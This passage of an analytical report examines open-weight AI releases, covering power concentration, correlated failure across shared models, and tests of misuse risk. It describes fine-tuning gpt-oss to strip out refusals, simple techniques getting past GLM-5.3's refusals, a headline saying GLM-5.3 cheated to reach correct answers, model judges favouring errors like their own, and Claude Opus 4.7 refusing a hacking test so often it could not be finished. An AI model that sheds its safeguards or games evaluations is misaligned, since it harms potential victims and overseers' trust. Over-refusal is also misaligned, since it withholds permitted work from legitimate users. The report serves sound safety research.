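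How much a release helps these groups depends on what they already have. The Chinese government can draw on some of the world's best open models, made by companies in its own country, so an American model of similar quality would add little. An authoritarian government without its own AI industry might gain more, since it would no longer depend on a foreign provider that could cut it off, but it can already download Chinese models. A release clearly changes the balance only when the model is better than those already available, which is also when it would most help independent newspapers and opposition parties.

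### Amodei's "false choice"

On 15 August 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on X that it was a "false choice" to say that power must either go to a few chosen companies and politicians through regulation or spread through open access (Ma, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Fortune, 2026). Anthropic sells hosted access to Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the question. It did not sign an industry letter defending open weights that July, although Amodei said that it had never sought a ban on them (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Axios, 2026).

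Amodei argued that AI tends to concentrate power whatever governments do. He attributed this to scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power and data. If better models always require more chips, the organisations with the most chips will lead. He agreed that open weights help somewhat, but thought they mainly move power towards whoever has the most computing power, roughly the leading AI companies and perhaps their hardware suppliers.

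Scaling laws describe how models improve, which isn't enough to predict who will hold political power. Amodei's conclusion also depends on the extra abilities continuing to give their owners a decisive advantage. If models eventually became good enough for most purposes, open copies would matter more because further improvements would make less difference.

He would instead limit the leading companies through fair institutions. He compared these institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He also said that rules can favour smaller competitors, citing SB 53, a Californian law that he said exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

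Critics suspect that such rules would protect companies like Anthropic. When a senator expressed alarm at Anthropic's report of an AI-assisted cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," according to Fortune. Regulatory capture means an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares safety tests for open models to an approval process for generic drugs that established drug companies have made too expensive for anyone else to pass. The comparison describes a possible abuse but is not evidence that a particular test would work that way.

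Amodei is right that the choice is false. A government can allow open models and still regulate the companies that own the largest computers, and it can require those companies to share access without publishing weights. Showing that the institutions he favors would work is harder, because courts can only restrain leaders who obey them, and someone attempting a coup would not.

Exempting small companies also may not protect the open models that would most affect who holds power. Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier. A hosted model can pass a safety test partly because its provider filters requests and watches for abuse, but an open model has to pass without those safeguards. A fair test could therefore approve the hosted version of a powerful model and block the release of its weights. That might be the right decision if misuse is dangerous enough, but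 it would leave the strongest systems with the companies that host them.

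## Monoculture: why shared models can fail together

Relying on a few hosted models can be dangerous even if their owners never abuse their power. This reliance is called monoculture, a term that also covers relying on different models with a shared origin. Monoculture can lead to correlated failure, in which failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Computer security specialists argued about a similar problem two decades ago, when most office computers ran Microsoft Windows.

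### The argument over Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk. Schneier, one of its seven authors, returned to the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), where he compared Windows to the potatoes of nineteenth-century Ireland. South American farmers grew hundreds of varieties, but Irish farmers grew only one, so a single disease could destroy the whole crop.

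Daniel Geer, the lead author, was most worried about cascades, in which each infected computer attacks others. He argued that a cascade spreads most easily when all the computers are alike, because an attack that works on one also works on the others. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, added that a popular product also attracts more attackers.

In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that diversity costs money. He pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets to save on maintenance, although a design defect could then ground every aircraft. In *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, Aucsmith (2003) also questioned what it means for computers to run "essentially the same software".

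By 2010 Schneier agreed with much of this. He noted that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because computers with the same operating system had different firewalls and antivirus programs. He added that experts can protect one system better than less skilled staff can protect two. He still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought protecting existing systems mattered more.

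A workshop held for the US Air Force in 2007 distinguished attacks that exploit mistakes in configuration, flaws in the software itself, and misplaced trust between computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported that a single standard set-up reduces mistakes in configuration, because experts can check it carefully, but makes a flaw in the software itself more damaging. The workshop recommended automated diversity, which randomly rearranges the internal layout of each copy of the software so that one attack does not work on all of them. This defence often turns a break-in into a crash, which is still a problem for anyone who needs the computer to stay on.

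CrowdStrike, which sells security software to large organisations, accidentally caused an outage on 19 July 2024. It sent out an update with 21 input fields to software that expected 20, according to its *Executive Summary* (2024), and Windows computers that loaded the update crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

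Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services, so a product's market share is a poor guide to how much damage its failure can do.

Diversity helped, since computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage*. Withdrawing the update centrally was less effective, because it protected computers that had not yet loaded the update but did not restart those that had crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. About 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July. CrowdStrike now sends such updates out in stages and gives customers more control over them.

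### The mathematics of correlated failure

Suppose *n* organisations use AI models, and each has a probability *p* of a serious failure on a given day. Let *r* be the correlation between the failures of any two organisations, where 0 means the failures are independent and 1 means the two always fail together. The expected number of failures is *np*, whatever *r* is.

Correlation changes how much the number varies from day to day. Each organisation contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, the usual measure of this spread. Each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs adds a further *rp*(1 − *p*). The total is:

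*variance = np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)*

With ten organisations and a 1% chance of failure, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Expected failures | Variance | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.545 | 5.3% | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1% | 1 in 100 |

The calculation for the middle row assumes a 50% chance each day that all ten organisations share one outcome, and independent outcomes otherwise. This assumption is needed because the correlation alone doesn't determine the last two columns.

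When many organisations share a model, days with any failure are much rarer than if each used a different one, but when the model fails, it fails for all of them at once. If one organisation's failure does the same harm however many others fail, sharing does not change the expected total harm. Monoculture increases it when simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number of failures at different times. For example, a hospital whose software fails can send patients to its neighbours, but not if their software has failed too.

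Suppose that *k* failures on the same day cause *k*² units of harm, so one failure causes 1 unit and ten cause 100. The expected daily harm is 0.109 units if failures are independent and 1 unit if they are perfectly correlated. A shared model would have to fail about one-ninth as often as the separate ones to cause the same expected harm.

Sharing a model can be safer when a system needs every part to work. Suppose ten companies form a supply chain that stops whenever any of them fails, and each fails on 1% of days. The chain stops on 9.6% of days if the failures are independent, but on only 1% if the companies all fail together. Schneier similarly argues that having different machines on a computer network gives more options to an attacker who needs only one way in.

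The chance of 1 in 10²⁰ applies only to accidents, because an attacker can deliberately work through the models one by one. Crispin Cowan, a security specialist, estimated in a message to the Bugtraq mailing list that two different systems take roughly twice as much effort to defeat as one (Cowan 2003, *Re*). On that reasoning, ten unrelated models would take about ten times the effort, which would deter a casual criminal more than a government.

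The calculation also holds *p* fixed, although sharing a model can change it. A popular model attracts more attackers, but its developer can also afford more testing. A much more reliable shared model can therefore still be the safer choice, even though its failures are correlated.

### When a more accurate algorithm makes decisions worse

Sharing a model can do harm even when the model doesn't fail. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two companies that each want to hire one person. Each company ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter, whose ranking is independent of the competitor's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every user the same ranking. The companies then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

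If two companies use the same algorithm to hire, the one that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. A human recruiter would assess the candidates independently and might notice a good one whom the algorithm underrated. This independent assessment can be worth more than the algorithm's extra accuracy.

A small example uses the Mallows model, one of the formulas that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 units to either company. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a company hires.

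| | Competitor uses a recruiter | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Company uses a recruiter** | 2.241 | 2.227 |
| **Company uses the algorithm** | 2.282 | 2.239 |

Each company does better with the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. Both therefore adopt it and get 2.239 units each, slightly less than the 2.241 they would get if both kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under this formula, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect.

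The loss in this example is only about 0.1%. In one of their own examples, which uses a different formula, it is about 4%, although they can construct cases in which monoculture turns a gain into a loss. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard formula, sharing an algorithm does no harm, and an algorithm much more accurate than the recruiters can improve the results. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concluded that monoculture there did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

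This problem arises when users compete for the same things, such as job candidates, borrowers or shares. Two clinics that use a model to summarise their own patients' notes are not competing, so neither is worse off if the other uses the same model. The result also depends on both companies getting the same ranking. They might make their rankings somewhat more independent by retraining an open model on their own records, or by giving a hosted one different instructions.

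### Being rejected everywhere

Monoculture can also concentrate harm on particular people. Suppose 1,000 good borrowers each apply to ten banks, and every bank wrongly rejects 10% of them, for a total of 1,000 wrongful rejections. If the banks' errors are independent, it is very unlikely that even one borrower will be turned down by all ten. If the banks use the same model in the same way, all ten will reject the same 100 people.

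Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenisation and measure it with a ratio:

*outcome homogenisation = observed share of people whom every decision-maker fails ÷ share expected if failures were independent*

A ratio of 1 means that people fail everywhere about as often as they would by chance. Suppose two banks each wrongly reject 10% of good borrowers. If their errors are independent, both banks will reject 1% of those borrowers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will reject 5.5%, so the ratio is 5.5.

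The ratio is designed to exclude the models' accuracy, so it cannot measure total harm. If the same two banks wrongly rejected only 1% each, with the same correlation, the ratio would rise to 50.5, although the share of people rejected by both would fall to about 0.5%. Universal rejection can also be justified, since someone who has not passed the bar exam should not be hired as a lawyer anywhere.

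Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared ingredients raise the ratio. They trained small models on data about German loans and the US population, giving the models either the same training examples or different examples from the same source. Sharing examples generally increased the number of people whom every model failed. Error rates were almost the same either way, so checking only accuracy would have missed the difference. Comparing racial groups also revealed little, because the models failed the same individuals more than the same groups.

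Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. In a test on photographs of celebrities, models built on OpenAI's CLIP shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch, though the researchers had expected them to share more. They suggested that CLIP's much broader training data had kept the models from learning the quirks of a small set of photographs.

How the base model was adapted also mattered. In both image and text experiments, models built by adding a simple final layer to an unchanged base model failed together more than fully fine-tuned ones. But in the text experiments, a method that left 99.92% of the base model's parameters unchanged produced about as many shared failures as full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter. Counting shared parameters is therefore a poor way to predict shared failures. These models were tiny by today's standards and performed simple classification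 tasks, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

### Comparing hosted and open models

When developers withhold weights, many organisations use the same few hosted models. Open models can have thousands of variants, but these may descend from only a few base models and inherit their flaws. The models in use can therefore be less diverse than their number suggests.

A better measure is the effective number, which is how many fully independent models would produce the same variance in the share of users who fail. For *n* equally popular models, each with the same failure rate and the same correlation *r* with every other, it is:

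*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)*

If variants had a correlation (*r*) of 0.5, a figure invented for illustration, ten of them would count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 independent models. A thousand would count as just under 2, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*. Three unrelated models would therefore provide more diversity than a thousand of these variants. Variants that people have retrained heavily might have a lower correlation.

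The security specialists had noticed that real variety was hard to get. Bradner (2004) calculated that if an organisation used ten unrelated operating systems, one flaw would put only about 10% of its computers at risk, but thought it nearly impossible to find more than three. Schneier wrote that "two is little better than one".

Hosted models do not automatically do better. If every customer of a model fails together, the effective number of models is 10,000 divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Four independent hosted models with equal market shares have an effective number of 4, but if one has 70% of the market and the others have 10% each, the effective number falls to 1.9. The providers may also have trained their models on similar data, which would reduce the number further.

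Publishing weights leaves the hosted models in place, so its effect on diversity depends on which users switch. Suppose an independent open model, whose variants all fail together, joins four hosted models with equal shares of users. If it takes a fifth of the users, drawn evenly from the four, the effective number of models rises from 4 to 5. If it takes four-fifths, the number drops to about 1.5. A popular model can therefore create a monoculture whether it is open or hosted.

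Hosted models have a strong advantage when a flaw needs repair. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 organisations use a model and its developer needs three days to fix a flaw. If the model is hosted, total exposure to the flaw is 3,000 organisation-days. If it is open and half of the organisations take another year to install the fixed version, the total is about 185,000. Retraining may have accidentally removed the flaw from some variants, but their owners may not know whether it did.

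The provider's ability to change every copy is also a danger. A bad update to a hosted model can disrupt all its users at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty software update did, while no developer can break copies already downloaded. Providers can reduce this danger by updating a few customers first and letting the others keep the old version until they have tested the new one. This slows central repair, which is valuable partly because it is fast, so providers need a faster route for urgent security fixes.

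Organisations worried about correlated failure can keep a second model in reserve. A downloaded copy of the same model would protect a hospital if its provider's servers went down, but it would have the same flaws. To protect against those flaws, the hospital needs a model with a different origin, either open or hosted.

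## Measurements of correlated failure between AI models

Using several models protects people only if the models fail on different cases. Bommasani and colleagues tested this on tiny models they trained for the purpose. Later researchers measured shared failures in commercial products and in hundreds of large language models, and found that models from different companies usually share far more failures than chance would produce. It is much harder to tell whether publishing weights increases or reduces this overlap.

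### Cases that every service gets wrong

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a 2020–2022 audit of commercial AI services. The services did fairly simple jobs, such as recognising spoken commands or judging whether a review was positive. For each job, the audit compared three competing products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Toups and colleagues counted the cases that all three got wrong, which they call systemic failures.

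In all eleven test datasets, systemic failures were more common than they would be if the services failed independently. On one dataset of spoken commands, Microsoft's service failed on 21.7% of recordings, IBM's on 25.9% and Google's on 47.2%. If these failures were independent, all three services would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. When Microsoft's service failed, both competitors also failed 59% of the time, so switching provider would often not have helped.

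When one company improved its service, it did little for the people whom every service had failed. Cases that both competitors had also got wrong made up 27% of the errors the company could have corrected, but only about 10% of the errors it did correct. In one instance, Amazon's service corrected 303 errors, none of them on cases that both competitors had got wrong.

Some of the overlap may reflect difficult data. If a tenth of the recordings were inaudible, all three services would fail on those recordings, however differently developers had built the services. Toups and colleagues had no trouble labelling a sample of the face photographs that produced shared failures, which suggests that the photographs were not hard for people, though they may still be hard for machines in general. Human experts share failures too. On a set of skin images, dermatologists were even more likely than AI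 models to all be right or all be wrong about the same image.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that there is no neutral baseline for judging whether models agree too much. The judgment depends on what the researcher thinks independent models would do, and on which models and questions the researcher includes.

### When two models choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests allow a finer measurement, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models on HELM, a set of tests from Stanford University, and of 349 open models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On the Hugging Face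 questions, most of which had ten options, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

Models matched more often when they had the same developer, a similar size, or the same base architecture. On HELM, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to the match rate, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 5 points when the other model was of average accuracy. So as models improve, their remaining errors may become more alike even if their developers are unrelated.

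Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Models' wrong answers can easily match more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models may also favour particular answer letters when they guess. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that such a preference produced the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, after accounting for differences in overall skill. But that pattern depended on one very small model, so the preference probably explains little of the overlap among large models.

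Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for chance with a measure they call CAPA:

*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would give the same answer about 65.3% of the time. If they in fact give the same answer 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. (The full version uses the probability that a model gives to each option, not just its final choice.)

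Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, as Kim and colleagues also found, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. But highly accurate models can still fail differently. *Monoculture Robust Learning (2026)* describes earlier research showing that many tasks have a large number of equally accurate models that make different predictions about particular people.

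Shared errors are especially a problem when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 when the researchers controlled for accuracy. A company that uses a second model to catch the first one's mistakes may therefore miss the mistakes that both make.

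### What shared errors do to job applicants

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using real CVs that 20 language models had rated. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the employers used 20 different models, about 20% got no interview. If they had all used the same model for the same job, they would have rejected the same 75%.

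Using different models therefore removed most of the universal rejection, but far more remained than independent decisions would have produced. Some of those 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, however.

Employers as a group hired best when each used a recent model from a different company. These models shared more errors than randomly selected models did, but their greater accuracy made up for it. Applicants who were hired were most likely to get a job they wanted when all the employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Reducing correlation can thus help applicants whom every employer would otherwise reject, while leaving others slightly worse off.

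### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in these studies are now old, but 2026 tests have found similar overlap among much stronger ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers, a task that developers often give to models when training others. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to only about 1.4 independent models by the effective-number formula. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between versions of Google's Gemini (0.40).

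Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate comes from one author at a private company and rests on only 17 problems that every model failed, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Even a few mistakes in the answer key would change it considerably, because each would count as a failure by every model.

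A vote among models is less useful when they share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* found that when models answered questions about Colombian law incorrectly, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code (2026)* reports a similar result for programs that twelve models wrote to solve 224 problems. Voting improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs failed independently. Combining programs from different models still worked better than combining several from one model.

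*Response drift across frontier large language models (2026)* measured how far models' answers deviated on 62 tasks. Eight models had nearly the same pattern of deviations, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. An organisation that wants a backup model should test particular pairs on its own work, since averages may not apply.

The measured correlation is even higher in forecasting, but harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimate the chance of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). By this measure, two people who correctly give every coin toss a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects unavoidable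 uncertainty about the future rather than a shared flaw.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Models can also give similar answers when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 open and closed models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored the answers' similarity with software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%, while answers to unrelated requests scored 10–20%. DeepSeek's open V3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o scored 81%, and both began phone-case advertisements with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

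Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that answers to the same request naturally resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests do. They took many of the original answers and compared pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 70–72%, about the same as the lowest averages between models.

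Some extra similarity remained. Even with a setting meant to increase variety, 61.2% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs of answers to the same request scored above 80% for similarity, against 20–32% of the pairs with different ideas. But nobody has shown that people's answers would be more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, which is also a very old human metaphor. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of them.

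For correlated failure, identical mistakes matter more than similar answers. If a hundred shops publish nearly the same advertisement, the result is dull but not a failure.

### Family trees and shared weaknesses

By August 2025, developers had published more than 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). The commentary, which argues for open release, cites these numbers as a sign of lively experimentation. They also mean that roughly 338,000 models came from three families. Each family includes several base models, and many derivatives may have hardly any users, so the counts don't measure how much real work depends on each family.

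Closely related models can share nearly all their errors. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which can also process images, gave the same answer on 97% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen model identically except for the random numbers used in training. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

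Models' shared origins explain only part of the overlap in their errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a shared base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to the match rate. The average match rate was about 30 points above chance, so unrelated models must also share many errors.

One likely reason for correlated failures is that developers train models on other models' answers, a practice called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness (2026)* notes that DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of Qwen and Llama. Other people have trained open models from five developers on answers attributed to the closed Claude Opus 4.5. A model's behavior can therefore spread to other models even if its developer never publishes the weights, and a family tree based only on weights won't show the connection.

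*Builder, Defender, Breaker (2026)* warns that models from different companies can remain vulnerable to the same attacks, and that coming from different companies is weak evidence that models fail independently, because their training data can overlap and they can share a base model. Ordinary safety scores don't show whether failures overlap. Two models that each resist 90% of attacks might both fail against the same 10%, or each might stop every attack that defeats the other.

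Withholding a model's weights doesn't remove the risk from attacks developed on open models. Someone can practise attacks on an open model in private, then try the successful ones on a hosted model. If the two share a weakness, releasing the open model has made the hosted one less safe. The hosted model's provider can still block suspicious requests and use the same open model to look for weaknesses before criminals do. Correlations between models' everyday errors are weak evidence about this risk, because an attacker needs only one shared weakness and can search for it.

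### Comparing open models with closed ones

Hossain and colleagues come closest to comparing open and closed models. Errors had an average correlation of 0.20 among five small open models and 0.44 among six leading closed ones, but only 0.07 between an open model and a closed one. Adding the five open models to the six closed ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8.

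The open models were much less accurate than the closed ones (wrong 34% of the time, compared with 11%), so this is weaker evidence that open models add diversity than it looks. Small closed models might have added just as much diversity, and an open model as good as Claude Opus 5 might share most of Opus 5's errors. The link between accuracy and shared errors makes that fairly plausible.

The figure of 3.8 also gives each model equal weight. If only 10% of users chose the open models, the same correlations would give an effective number of about 2.2, even ignoring the difference in error rates.

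The other main studies say less about openness.

| Study | Models | Comparison of open with closed |
|---|---|---|
| Toups and colleagues | Commercial hosted services | None |
| Kim and colleagues | 349 open models, and a separate mixed group of 71 | None, and the two groups answered different sets of questions |
| Goel and colleagues | 130 open models | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | More than 70 open and closed models | Individual pairs, such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o |
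| Chen | 67 open and closed models | By model family rather than by openness |
| Spiro | Three closed models | None |

None of these studies isolates the effect of release on correlated failure. A first step would be to match open and closed models of similar accuracy and age, give them the same tasks, and compare how strongly their errors correlate within and between the two groups. This would separate the effect of openness from that of accuracy, but it would not show how a release changes correlated failure, because that depends on which users switch to the released model and what they used before.

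To find out whether releasing model weights reduces correlated failure, researchers would have to follow organisations rather than models. They could record which model each organisation uses before and after a major open release, and regularly test all the organisations' systems on the same tasks. For comparison, they would need similar organisations that could not adopt the new model, perhaps because their rules forbid models from its developer's country. If release reduces correlated failure, simultaneous failures should fall more among the organisations that could switch. The researchers would also have to count total failures, since an organisation might switch to a model that fails independently but more often.

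Even this comparison could miss part of the effect, because closed developers may train on the new model's answers and so change the systems used by organisations that never adopted the new model.

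## Experiments and tests on how much open weights add to misuse

Nobody has counted the crimes that a published model made possible. Criminals who run a model on their own machines leave no records with its developer, and victims of fraud rarely learn what software the fraudster used. Researchers therefore test what open models can do, usually on written questions or in simulated computer networks, and then reason about what criminals might do with them.

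### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous before the company published it in August 2025. The team retrained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two versions, as a capable attacker might. Most developers had only measured how often their open models refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a model that users can retrain.

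The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity training used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

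The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge and finding mistakes in written procedures. On OpenAI's own four tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one test and lower on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures.

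Retraining barely improved the model's hacking ability, and the model still scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test. In the simulated networks, all the models failed every time without hints.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, although gpt-oss did clearly better on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. The team had not retrained the Chinese models as it had gpt-oss, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added.

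OpenAI rates an ability "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI published the weights.

The margin below OpenAI's High threshold in biology may have been narrow. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but it was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The tests also complicate the case for filtering training data. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology-related data, yet gpt-oss did as well in biology as a closed model trained without that reduction. Halving the data may be too little to make a difference.

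Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged its model against a moving baseline, by its own rules and without outside oversight. SecureBio and other outside groups helped or commented, but OpenAI alone made the decisions. Wallace and colleagues raised part of this objection themselves. They called the marginal risk small but warned that small increases can add up, so developers should also consider absolute risk.

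### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

A year later, open models were much better at hacking. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company announced the model in August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying a release for safety.

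*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack a system) without human help. Anthropic had announced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, in April and given it only to trusted defenders.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on a test that uses flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On another test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, where its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed.

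GLM-5.3, working with human researchers, found several previously unknown flaws in a browser component and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version of the model turned two known flaws into an exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. Exploits this cheap are especially dangerous for organisations that are slow to install updates.

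Fasano and colleagues then tested the safeguards. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The quality of the safeguards, rather than the release of the weights, explains part of this difference, since a hosted GLM-5.3 with equally weak safeguards would also have been useful to criminals. But Z.ai could have strengthened the safeguards on a hosted model, whereas people would soon have removed better refusals from an open one.

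Anthropic has a commercial interest here too, since its study makes a cheaper competitor look dangerous and Claude look safe. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the large American developers are warning of risk just as Chinese open models erode their commercial advantage. The other side also has interests. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, names Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, as Anthropic's main opponent.

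Independent tests support much of what Anthropic found. Twelve days before the study, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model. The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none and completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model.

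The non-profit SaferAI had earlier found that GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the hacking or biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

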